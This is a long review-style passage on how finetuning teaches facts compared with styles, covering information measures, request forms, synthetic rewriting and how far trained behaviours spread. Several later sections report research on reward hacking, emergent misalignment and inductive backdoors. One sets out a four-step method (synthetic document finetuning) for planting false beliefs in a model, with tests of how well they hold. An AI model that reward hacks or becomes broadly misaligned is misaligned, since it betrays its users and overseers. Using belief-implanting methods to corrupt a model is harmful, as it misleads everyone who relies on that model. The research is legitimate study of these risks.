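EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training example when it first appears in training, and L is the finished model's average loss on fresh examples of the same kind. The sum measures how poorly the model predicted the training answers when they first appeared. Subtracting n × L removes the loss the finished model would still have on n new examples, leaving the information that carries over.

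Suppose a model learns to sort emails into four folders. Each of the first four answers carries 2 bits of surprise, and then the model learns the rule and makes no more mistakes, so the total after ten emails is 8 bits. New emails would carry no surprise for the trained model, so the EDL is 8 bits. Now suppose the model learns ten random numbers between 1 and 1,000 instead. Each carries about 10 bits of surprise, for a total of about 100. Each new number would still carry about 10 bits for the trained model, so the EDL is zero, even if the model has memorised all ten.

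Donoway and colleagues reach the same conclusion about random labels in general. Yellow-card totals for unrelated referees behave like random labels, because knowing one total doesn't help predict another. This fairly describes how facts differ from styles, but it doesn't make the facts worthless. If the fresh examples were questions about the same referees in different words, the model's knowledge would carry over and the measure would count it.

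*Bits That Count* applies EDL to real finetuning and provides the most direct evidence that it matters whether the information is new to the model. Drawing out an ability the model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to a comparable standard. Sometimes a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance. The experiments covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, and included controlled tests of whether the model's prior knowledge explained the results.

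These results are useful here because they compare familiar abilities with new ones, without involving styles or facts. They suggest that a new skill, such as the invented operation a ◊ b, would also take a lot of training, even though developers would call it a task. This fits the earlier finding by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones.

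A style is easy to teach for two reasons. The model already has it, so the first example has a large effect, and every later example teaches the same thing again. A collection of arbitrary facts has neither advantage. A new skill has only the second, which is probably why finetuning can teach one with enough examples.

### Which new facts come cheaply

Many real facts are less arbitrary than an invented referee's yellow cards. If a company opens an office in Munich, its staff are probably paid in euros, and a model that knows where Munich is can predict this before being trained on it. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze studied when a model can use such connections to learn new facts with little training.

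Their experiment worked like this:

1. Take something the model has learned in pretraining, such as the continent on which each place lies.
2. Give each continent a random animal. Europe might get the crab and Asia the zebra.
3. Finetune the model on the animals for some of the places, without mentioning continents. The training sentences describe emblems in a novel, for instance that the emblem of Italy shows the crab.
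4. Ask about places that were not in the training data. A model that has learned to pair Paris with the crab should also choose the crab for Munich, if it uses what it knows about continents.

A pattern in the facts can greatly reduce how much a model has to learn. Suppose 300 places are spread over six continents, and each continent has its own animal. Memorising which of the six animals belongs to each place takes about 2.6 bits per place, or 775 bits in total. A model that sorts the places by continent has to learn only six pairings. Picking each animal from the 179 that Mehri and Schütze used takes about 7.5 bits per pairing, or 45 bits in total.

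Mehri and Schütze wanted to predict which kinds of prior knowledge would produce this saving. Before finetuning, they trained a simple classifier to name the continent from the model's internal representation of a word such as "Paris". The classifier could only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the representation. If it also did well on places it had not seen, the continent was linearly readable, meaning the model had stored it in a simple form.

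They tested 70 relations, such as the city where a company has its headquarters and the official language of a town's country, on 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Linear readability strongly predicted how often a finetuned model chose the right animal for a new place or company, with correlations across relations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model.

How well the model could recall the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74 that fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 when Mehri and Schütze controlled for readability. Readability still had correlations of 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and how often the names occur in pretraining text. Replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories made almost no difference on the one model where they tried it.

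The models' mistakes also suggest that finetuning builds on the simple structure in the representations more than on the answers the original model would give if asked. A model that gave Munich the zebra, for example, had in effect put Munich in Asia. About 21.5% of such errors matched one of the classifier's top three answers for that name, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled the errors at random. Only 11.5% matched one of the original model's top three answers, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Most errors matched neither set of answers.

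This is still a correlation, because Mehri and Schütze did not make a relation more readable and check whether the new facts then spread further. The models also chose from a short list of animals, which is easier than answering freely. Every model learned its training pairs perfectly, even when it did badly on new names, so the results concern generalisation rather than memorisation.

They do suggest that the grid study tested facts that are unusually hard to learn. Zhao and colleagues picked at random between contradictory facts so that general knowledge wouldn't help. A company's real records contain many regularities, such as delivery times that depend on the region or discounts that depend on the type of customer. If these follow groupings that the model already represents simply, it may need to see only some of the facts to get the rest right, though it can't infer serial numbers or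 exact prices this way.

### Why exact figures may be hard

The grid study found numbers harder to teach than categories but did not convincingly explain why. The work on capacity and prior knowledge suggests several explanations, but they are hypotheses, since none of these experiments tested them against each other.

The simplest explanation is that the model has no existing category to connect an exact figure with. It may group referees by country or by era, but it presumably has no group for referees who issued 317 yellow cards. Its general knowledge can suggest a plausible size for the answer, which would explain why the wrong answers in the grid nearly always had the right order of magnitude. This helps very little, because knowing that a number between 1 and 1,000 has three digits still leaves about 9.8 of the original 10 bits to learn.

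The evidence is mixed on whether models represent numbers badly in the first place. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that models represent numbers accurately, and so systematically that the representations are largely interchangeable between model families. If so, the model represents 317 accurately, and the difficulty is in linking it to one particular referee.

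A sequence such as 911 can be a quantity or a string of digits, and *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that models mix the two when they judge similarity. A model may treat 578 as similar both to 579, which is close in value, and to 178, which shares two of its digits. This might make a figure easier to confuse with others. If so, models' wrong answers should often be close to the right one or share digits with it. But the grid study published only one wrong answer, 912 instead of 578, and it fits neither pattern.

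The training loss may also be partly responsible, because it depends only on the probability of the correct next token. If 578 is a single token, then 579 and 912 are equally wrong, and the loss doesn't favor the closer number. If each digit is a separate token, predicting the 5 correctly lowers the loss, but the 7 and the 8 are still arbitrary. This would explain why Zhao and colleagues rarely saw near misses. It wouldn't explain why numbers are harder than categories, because the loss doesn't favor a nearly correct fossil either.

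The remaining possibility is that the figures in the grid simply contained more bits than the categories did. This could matter a lot because, as the planted secrets show, a model that has stored most of a long answer still fails the test. To check, researchers could teach one model to link each of 4,000 invented people with a number from 1 to 1,000, and another to link each of them with one of 1,000 equally familiar nouns. Both sets would contain about 40,000 bits. If the nouns were just as hard to learn, the amount of information would explain the difficulty with numbers. If the nouns were easier, something about numbers themselves would be part of the cause.

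## Whether the training text resembles the question

Gemini's training text resembled the test in the tone experiment but not in the Wikipedia experiment, and this mismatch could make facts look harder to teach than they are. The grid study also found that format matters, but it couldn't separate a model's failure to store a fact from its failure to produce the fact when asked in an unfamiliar way. Several other experiments come closer to separating the two.

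### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li gave the clearest early demonstration. They wrote a six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 invented people, always giving the details in the same order, from birth date to place of work. They trained a small model from scratch on all the biographies, then finetuned it on questions and answers about half of the people. Finally, they asked it the same questions about the other half, when it had been trained only on their biographies.

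The model got 9.7% of the test questions right. It could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly and answer nearly every question it had trained on, so neither poor memorisation nor lack of practice with questions explains the failure. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times did no better.

Varying the biographies made a huge difference:

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Questions answered correctly |
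|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the six facts from the model's internal representations at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifiers could barely read the employer until just before the text named it. The model had apparently learned something like "a person born on this date, who went to this university and studied this subject, works for Meta". That lets it recite the biography but doesn't help it answer a question that gives only the person's name. When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could read all six facts as soon as the name appeared.

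This explains why sentence order matters so much. If the employer always follows the degree subject, the model can use the earlier sentences as a cue, but shuffling makes the name the only reliable cue. The model with one biography per person did best on birth dates, at 33%, because the birth date always came straight after the name.

Two other changes raised accuracy without rewriting the original biographies. When the training text included questions about half of the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the rest, even with only one biography per person. In another version, the researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and finetuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general English text instead had no such effect, so the model seems to have learned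 from the celebrities to attach this kind of fact to a name.

The training data for these small models consisted almost entirely of biographies. Internet text states many facts in many wordings and includes many questions and answers, so a model pretrained on it may already have learned what these small models did not.

### Questions before documents

In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2, an ordinary pretrained model. They took the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films of 2023 and had a language model write roughly five questions on each. They used 256 articles as the new material to learn and 1,720 others for practice. The test questions were closed-book, except in the last row of the table.

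| Training | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| New articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then the practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Practice questions and articles, then the new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

The pretrained model in the second row did better than the small biography models, but it still got most questions wrong, even though training had brought its perplexity on the articles down to 1. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 1 means that the loss is zero and the model predicts every token with certainty.

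The third and fourth rows use the same articles and questions in a different order. The model learned far more from the new articles when it was trained to answer questions before it was trained on the articles. Learning the short-answer format can't explain the difference, because the model in the third row was trained on the same questions, only later. Starting with a round of questions alone raised the smaller model's score further, to 48.1%.

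Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model with this practice stores facts in a way that suits later questions. The article on *Oppenheimer* says that Jennifer Lame handled the editing, in a sentence that doesn't name the film. A model can learn to predict that sentence from the ones around it, much as the biography model did, but to answer "Who edited *Oppenheimer*?" it has to link the editor to the film's title. Giving more weight during training to the words that would later be answers did not help.

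Practice questions on subjects other than films also helped. The smaller model scored 36.9% when it trained on them before the articles, compared with 23.6% when it trained on them afterward. So the model learned a general way of taking in articles, along with something specific to films.

### Practising the form without the facts

Real articles make it hard to tell whether a model has stored a fact badly or merely can't respond to the question. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two in an experiment from October 2026. They call the wording through which someone asks for a fact its request form, and they trained two copies of a small open model, Pythia-410M, in two stages:

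1. **Request-form training.** Both copies learn the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy sees only statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other sees the same facts as statements and in four more forms: a label ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and an instruction to name the capital. The two sets of text are the same length.
2. **Target-fact training.** Both copies learn the capitals of 1,000 new countries from identical text, which contains only statements. They see each new fact about 11 times.

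The researchers then asked both copies for 300 of the new capitals in several forms. Of these forms, only the plain statement in the first row had appeared in either stage of training.

| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
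| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies completed the trained statement almost every time and assigned about the same probability to the right answer. But when the request was a list entry, one copy never produced the capital and the other nearly always did. Since both had trained identically on the new facts, the difference must come from their training on other countries.

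Training longer on the facts did not help. When Jang and colleagues made the second stage four times as long, the copy trained only on statements still scored 0.0% on the list form in all eight repetitions.

The facts in the first stage did not have to be correct either. In one variation, the model practised with every country paired with another country's capital. Its average score on the list entry and "The capital of X:" was 68%, against 1% after practice on statements only and 98% after practice on correct facts in five forms. The wrong answers may not be the main reason it scored below 98%, since this variation used only the label form. Practice on currencies, in two forms, gave 94%.

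In another variation, the model was trained without the first stage's extra forms, but 50 of the 1,000 new facts appeared in all five forms. List-form accuracy on facts that had appeared only as statements rose from 0% to 38%, and it reached 74% when 200 facts appeared in all five forms. When the 50 facts were instead reworded as other statements, accuracy was 0.3%. Varied wording therefore isn't enough if none of the variants resembles the request.

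The 97.7% is easy to overrate, however, because the "unseen" list entry is the label form from the first stage with a hyphen in front of it. The model had practised producing capitals after "Capital of A:", so the experiment is convincing evidence that practice with a form transfers to new facts, but much weaker evidence that it transfers to new forms. When the request was less like anything in the first stage, as in "X capital:" or "X's capital is", practice helped only a little, and on one reworded statement the practised copy did worse.

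The wording at the end of the request mattered most. Changing the list entry to "- Capital of X is" raised the unpractised copy's accuracy from 0% to 94.8%. Across 16 wordings, accuracy was 2% when only the last word matched the training sentence and 97% when the last four words did. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request made almost no difference.

*User as Engram* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a method that writes personal facts into a model by small local edits. When a fact was stored under one wording, the model answered half of 20 reworded requests, mostly those ending in the same words. This is weaker support than it looks, because the method is designed to tie each fact to a particular phrase.

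### Swapping the context state

Jang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model. They focused on the model's representation of the last token in the request just before it answers, which they call the context state. When they copied the context state from "The capital of X is" into the same model while it was processing the list entry, accuracy on the list entry rose from 0% to 96.3%. Copying the list entry's context state into the statement cut accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Accuracy on the list entry did not recover when they inserted a random set of numbers of the same size or copied the representation of the country's name.

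The transplanted state didn't need to come from the same fact. One taken from a request about another country's capital gave 95.1%, and one from a request about a currency gave 94.6%, so the state can't be supplying the answer. It seems to carry something closer to "now complete the statement", which lets the model use a fact it has already stored.

The last word explains some of this. Swapping the state in the earliest layer amounts to replacing the colon with the word "is", and the researchers had already shown that rewriting the request this way works. Even a state from "The weather today is" restored 73% when inserted at the fourth layer. By the sixth layer, it restored only 2%, while states from requests about a country still restored 70% or more. The later state therefore contains more than the identity of the last word.

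One experiment changed the context state during learning but kept the training text the same. The model trained on the usual statements about the new capitals, but as it predicted each capital, the researchers shifted its context state towards the state that a different request form produces. They measured this shift on other facts and removed it before the test.

| Model | No nudge | Random nudge | Nudge towards other request forms |
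|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |

(The scores are for "The capital of X:", a form that played no part in constructing the nudge.)

This suggests a mechanism for the failure. Training on a statement changes the weights so that the answer follows from the model's state at that moment. If another request puts the model in a very different state, those changes may have little effect. Earlier practice with several forms makes the states more alike, so a fact learned in one form becomes available in the others. This fits another measurement from the same paper: the states for the statement and the list entry stayed similar through the layers of the practised copy but diverged in the unpractised one.

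The basic result held for currencies, populations, founders of organisations and birth years, for a Llama model, and for LoRA, where practice raised list-form accuracy from 0% to 84%. Qwen was a partial exception, scoring 60% on the list form with no special practice, presumably because its pretraining had covered such forms well. None of the models had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and every fact came in a sentence built from a template. A current chat model has had a lot of practice with questions and lists, so it is unlikely to fail as completely.

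### Rewriting whole collections

If stating a fact in many ways during training makes it easier to recall, a developer can have a language model rewrite the source documents before training on them. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called EntiGraph. A language model lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then writes a new text about how two or three of them are related in that document, and repeats this for many combinations.

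"Synthetic continued pretraining" used a method called EntiGraph, in which GPT-4 Turbo generated 455 million tokens of text from 265 articles and short books totaling about 1.3 million tokens. Training Llama 3 8B on the generated text raised its closed-book accuracy on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions from 39.5% to 56.2%. Retrieval raised the original model's accuracy to 60.4%, so training delivered 80% of the improvement that retrieval did. Training on the original documents left the model slightly worse than no training at all, and training on simple paraphrases helped much less than training on the EntiGraph text.

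More than format is involved here. Yang and colleagues argue that EntiGraph rearranges knowledge. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, the generated text may state the link between A and C, which the source never spelled out. They model accuracy after t rounds of generation as:

Acc(t) ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links that the source states directly, and C is the further share that a reader could deduce. Each aₖ is the chance that one round covers a link of a given kind, and μ(k) is the share of links of that kind. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then more slowly as only the rarely covered links remain, and it cannot exceed p + C. The formula fits EntiGraph's results well. It also means that some of EntiGraph's gain comes from writing out implications that a finetuned model has difficulty deriving.

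In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose study strategies for each document, such as making a timeline, inventing an analogy or quizzing itself, and then write new text following each one. They compared this with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B, generating about 4 billion words for each method. They tested the results on 3,449 questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia and on a separate set of questions about companies' financial filings.

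| Training on the source documents | Obscure Wikipedia facts | Facts in financial filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Repetition of the originals | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

These results suggest that format is not the whole explanation. The generated questions and answers matched the form of the test and covered the test answers at least as well as any other method, but Active Reading still did much better. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of their texts, which repeated the same phrases less often. However, the Wikipedia facts had very likely appeared in the model's pretraining data, so some of the gain may come from strengthening facts that the model had half learned.

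Accuracy on the original questions fell substantially when the researchers added more Wikipedia articles to the training set, up to 16 times as many. They recovered it by raising the learning rate and mixing in a lot of ordinary pretraining text. They then applied Active Reading to all 6 million articles, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, up from 7.3%. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1%. The training run processed 8 trillion tokens in total, so it was effectively pretraining.

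Newer work has raised the scores but still needs nearly as much generated text. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined generated questions and answers with Active Reading documents, using the same articles and books as EntiGraph. After training on 700 million tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.0% without retrieval, about 2.6% better in relative terms than the same model with retrieval. A refined version beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and test. Larger models needed less text. The researchers estimate that to match retrieval, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model would need about 100 times as many generated tokens as the source contained, and a 1.7-billion-parameter one about 800 times.

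The exact method of rewriting may matter less than the amount and variety of the rewrites. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only seven fixed prompts to produce rewrites such as a mind map, a case study or a teacher's explanation. With the same number of training tokens, this method matched or beat both EntiGraph and Active Reading. On 200 Wikipedia passages, raising the number of rewrites per passage from 5 to 27 increased accuracy from 58.2% to 70.7%.

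Varied wording does not always help, though. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that repeating the original text improved recall for about 20 exposures, after which the model overfitted and got worse. Paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40 exposures. But larger batches, which mix more general text into each training step, prevented most of the damage without paraphrasing. For a model with 1 billion parameters, paraphrases were slightly harmful. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to varied wording may therefore come from reduced overfitting, which other methods can also achieve.

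Generating all this text costs much more than producing the examples needed to teach a style. Zhao and colleagues taught each tone with 500 to 700 short dialogues. EntiGraph produced 350 tokens for every token in the source, or about 99,000 for each test question, and Active Reading produced over a million words for each of its Wikipedia questions. The documents also contain many facts that the tests didn't ask about, so the amount of text per fact is smaller. The price depends mostly on the model that generates the text. EntiGraph's output would cost $455 at $1 per million tokens and $13,650 at $30, not including training or the source text in every prompt.

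### How much of the gap is format

Format explains more of the failure when the facts are more artificial. It can account for nearly all of the failure with template sentences, as the change from 0.0% to 97.7% shows, but for much less with real articles.

The film experiment gives the best estimate, because its two main conditions used the same text. The smaller model scored 30.3% with the usual order of training and 72.2% with the article in its prompt, a gap of about 42 points. The best version of putting questions first recovered 18 of those points, or roughly two fifths of the gap, and about half of the gap for the larger model. The rest must have other causes, such as too few repetitions or the number of facts.

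The film material also resembles the articles that Gemini failed to learn, since both came from Wikipedia, covered a single year and were tested with closed-book questions. An improvement of 16 to 18 points is large for a developer, but the scores for tones and events were 85 points apart. Rewriting the text can add more. Active Reading scored 47 points higher than plain repetition on the Wikipedia facts, but it also changed the variety of the text and how often each fact appeared in new words. Format, in the narrow sense of whether the training text looks like the test, therefore probably explains a substantial part of the gap but not most of it.

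Matching the format also has a drawback. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) points out that a model trained on generated questions and answers learns only from the facts the question writer picked. Documents cover more facts but don't teach the model how to answer, which is a good reason to use both.

### Is learning a request form a task?

Learning to answer a form of request is much like other task customisation. What the model learns applies to facts it hasn't seen, carries over from currencies to capitals, and holds up even when the training answers are wrong. It also takes few examples, as with the 30 dialogues in LIMA. By this standard, the model that scored 0.0% on the list form had learned the facts but lacked a little task customisation.

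Defenders of the slogan can cite this result as evidence that form is the easy part, as they claimed. Their opponents can reply that the same finetuning also taught a small model 1,000 new facts, at least well enough for it to repeat them in the trained form.

Unlike most task customisation, learning a request form works much better before or during fact training than after it. Allen-Zhu and Li could not fix the single-biography model with any amount of question training afterwards, because it had attached the facts to the wrong cues. In the film experiment, questions that came after the articles added only about 3 points for the smaller model. A developer can usually add a tone at the end of training, but by then it may be too late to make badly stored facts easy to recall.

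Practice answering questions can still help current assistants, even though their developers have already trained them on huge numbers of questions. Han and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, which had had that training. They found that adding questions and answers about unrelated medical documents helped it learn from rewritten stories. Questions about the stories themselves helped more, because they taught the model some of the facts as well as the habit of recalling them.

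## Whether behaviours pass the tests that facts fail

Researchers also tend to give facts harder tests than styles. They usually check a trained tone on prompts much like the training prompts, as in the Gemini tone experiment, but check trained facts with reworded questions and reasoning problems. A tone might fade just as quickly on prompts equally far from the training data, in which case the low scores for facts would partly reflect the choice of test.

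### Moving both tests the same distance

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model to be sarcastic, and another to know that a fire closed the port of Holyhead in May 2026 (an invented event). Each copy trains on 500 short chats. In the first set, users bring up everyday matters and the replies are sarcastic. In the second, users ask about the port and the replies mention the fire. A matched test would then try both copies at three distances:

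| Distance from training | Sarcastic tone | Invented event |
|---|---|---|
| Near: new wording, same kind of chat | A user complains about a late train | A user asks why Holyhead closed |
| Further: a different kind of task | A user asks for a product description | A user asks for corrections to a guidebook page that lists the port as open |
| Far: nothing in the prompt resembles the training chats | A user asks for a computer program, and the tester reads its error messages | A user asks how to take a car from London to Dublin, a trip that often goes through Holyhead |

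The Gemini tone experiment covered only the first row. The Wikipedia exam belongs in the second because it moved from articles to questions, and the reasoning problems in the grid study belong in the third.

The scores also need a common scale, because an error message leaves little room for sarcasm and some routes to Dublin avoid Holyhead anyway. One solution is to run the untrained model on every prompt twice, once as it is and once with an added line such as "Be sarcastic" or "A fire has closed Holyhead". If B is the untrained model's score, P is its score with the added line, and F is the finetuned model's score, the share of the possible effect that training achieved is:

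R = (F − B) / (P − B)

For example, if B were 5%, P 75% and F 40%, R would be 0.5. Facts would be harder to generalise than tones only if R fell faster for the fire than for the sarcasm.

One difference would remain even then, because spreading everywhere is a success for a tone and a fault for a fact.

Nobody appears to have run this test in full. The closest evidence comes from separate studies of how far behaviours spread and how far thoroughly trained facts spread.

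### How far trained behaviours spread

The best-known example of a behaviour spreading is emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after finetuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) explains that such training can lead a model to give harmful replies to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and also obtained it by training on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance.

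*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports how often three finetuned models gave misaligned replies to 168 prompts outside the training subject, with eight replies to each prompt. The rate was 26.8% for the model finetuned on medical data, 34.5% for the one finetuned on financial data and 27.3% for the one finetuned on sports data.

People describe this as broad generalisation, but similar figures for facts look like failure. The model that Raghavendra and colleagues trained on news events gained 25 points on multi-hop questions. That is close to the misalignment rates, assuming the original models almost never gave misaligned replies. The comparison is rough, because many different replies count as misaligned, while only one name answers the question about Miley Cyrus's father. Still, it suggests that researchers set a higher standard for learning facts than for learning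 behaviours.

Emergent misalignment is also uneven across test questions. Zhang and colleagues found that average harmlessness scores could range from 73 on some to 99 on others. They also compared the model's internal representations of the training and test prompts. The more these overlapped before finetuning, the more similarly finetuning tended to shift them. This resembles Jang and colleagues' finding that a trained fact is available mainly when the request puts the model in a state like the one in training, though Zhang and colleagues measured only a correlation.

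The kind of distance also matters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the subject and the task separately. Misalignment remained substantial when the subject changed but the task did not, and dropped sharply when the task changed, even between similar subjects. For instance, models trained on misaligned tutoring were much more misaligned on tutoring prompts across subjects than models trained on misaligned critiques. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rewrote training prompts in other formats without changing their content, and found that format alone could greatly affect how much misalignment the training caused.

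Behaviours, like facts, weaken when the task changes, which is probably the most useful result for comparing the two. Fact tests usually make this kind of change, moving from completing an article to answering a question or solving a problem while keeping the same subject. Tone tests usually keep the task and change the subject, which is the easier change for a behaviour.

Some trained behaviours hardly spread. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that finetuning on well-behaved examples could cause misalignment, but mainly in the subject of the training data. The model Llama-3.2-3B was misaligned in 31.2% of privacy tests after training on privacy examples and in 13% after training on safety examples, which was the main case of spread between subjects.

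Finetuning can change behaviour far from the training data without spreading the trained trait. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer coastal teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but usually in a similar direction. Zhang and colleagues found that training on even the top-voted answers to chemistry questions caused broad misalignment, though less than training on the most down-voted ones. Good answers presumably don't teach bad behaviour, so part of the effect may be a loss of earlier safety training.

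Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that reported rates of emergent misalignment depend on the small set of test questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds, and can reflect a loss of ability as well as misalignment. Emergent misalignment shows that a behaviour can appear in contexts far from its training data, but not that it does so reliably.

Training on facts can have a similar effect. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, a model finetuned to give outdated names for birds then behaved as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Each bird name is a small fact, but together the names had a pattern that the model could apply elsewhere, much as it would a tone.

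### Political conversations and factual documents

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compared training on political conversations with training on documents about subjects such as factory farming, and tested both with questions at several distances from the training data. The ideological shift from the conversations was smaller on more distant questions, but it still appeared on the task about gender bias. The documents had an effect only on directly related questions, and none on even loosely related ones.

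Both effects faded, but the factual one faded sooner, so at face value the difference remains in a matched test. However, the tests were not really equally far from the training data, because even the nearest one involved a change of format for the models trained on documents.

The last step was also harder for the factual models. A model can accept every claim in a document about factory farming and still write the same dinner menu, because what it should do about those claims depends on its values, whereas a political opinion already includes a value. In a fairer task, the fact alone would determine the right action, as in the trip to Dublin.

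*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* describes finetuning a model on an invented report from 2027, in which a prestigious research consortium concludes that leading AI models qualify for moral personhood. The model readily accepted this. Its answers to some questions about the moral importance of AI changed significantly, but its behaviour hardly changed in other contexts.

Documents can also change behaviour more directly. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The documents contained no demonstrations, but training on them could raise or lower the amount of reward hacking. These preliminary results suggest that a claim about the model itself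 can affect what it does even when the training text is very different from the task, perhaps because such a claim describes the behaviour directly.

### Training one fact as thoroughly as a tone

Most experiments on facts give each fact little training compared with a tone. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) removes much of that difference. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic studied it in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, using false claims so that they could tell the training from what the model had already learned. Their method has four steps:

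1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and list the key facts.
2. Have a language model think of documents that might mention each key fact, such as news articles or textbook chapters.
3. Have it write the documents, then check them against the description and revise them.
4. Finetune the target model on the documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply finetuning had implanted 24 false claims. They usually trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each claim, using 40,000 documents about it, averaging about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

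That is about 20 million tokens for a single claim, all of it new text, and about 80 times as much training as each fact received in the small runs of the grid study. The number of examples is much closer to the number shown for each tone in the Gemini experiment.

One of the claims was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The tests for this claim and the others went well beyond asking for the temperature:

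| Test | What the model had to do | Result after SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | Usually applied the claim |
| Implication | Describe safety rules for a bakery's kitchen | Usually reasoned from the claim |
| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's maintenance budget | Usually reasoned from the claim |
| Warning | Answer after a notice that its recent training included something false | Only slightly less likely to support the claim |
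| Critique | Find the errors in a text based on the claim | Usually missed the false claim |
| Debate | Defend its view over four turns against another model | Usually kept to the claim |

(The results exclude the most implausible claims.)

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a Qwen model would abandon the false claims if it reasoned before answering. They had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions. The extra thinking made almost no difference. The model switched between the false and the true version during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

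A persuasive prompt also led the model to apply a claim in practical tasks and estimates, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a model trained to accept whatever facts its prompt listed. This training worked better than prompting alone, but the model still gave way under repeated objections and held out less well than models finetuned on a single fact. In these tests, facts in the weights withstood challenge better than facts in the prompt, although earlier experiments found that models reason better with facts in the prompt.

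These results seem to conflict with the knowing–using gap because the models were trained on varied documents, which narrowed the gap. When Slocum and colleagues replaced those documents with paraphrases of the original description, keeping the number of texts at 40,000, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones.

Variety may help partly because it makes some documents more likely to resemble the test. The description on which the documents were based included possible implications of the claim, and some of the 40,000 documents may have worked through consequences much like those tested. Slocum and colleagues point out that the practical tasks looked very different from the documents, but this difference in form doesn't rule out an overlap in content. The models could also write out their reasoning, unlike those in the hardest multi-hop experiments.

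The marking was also fairly generous. A judge decided whether each answer better fitted the false version or the true one, and Slocum and colleagues left out unclear answers. A model could pass by leaning towards the false version, without getting an exact figure right. In that respect, the test was closer to a check of tone than to the Wikipedia exam.

### The claims that did not take hold

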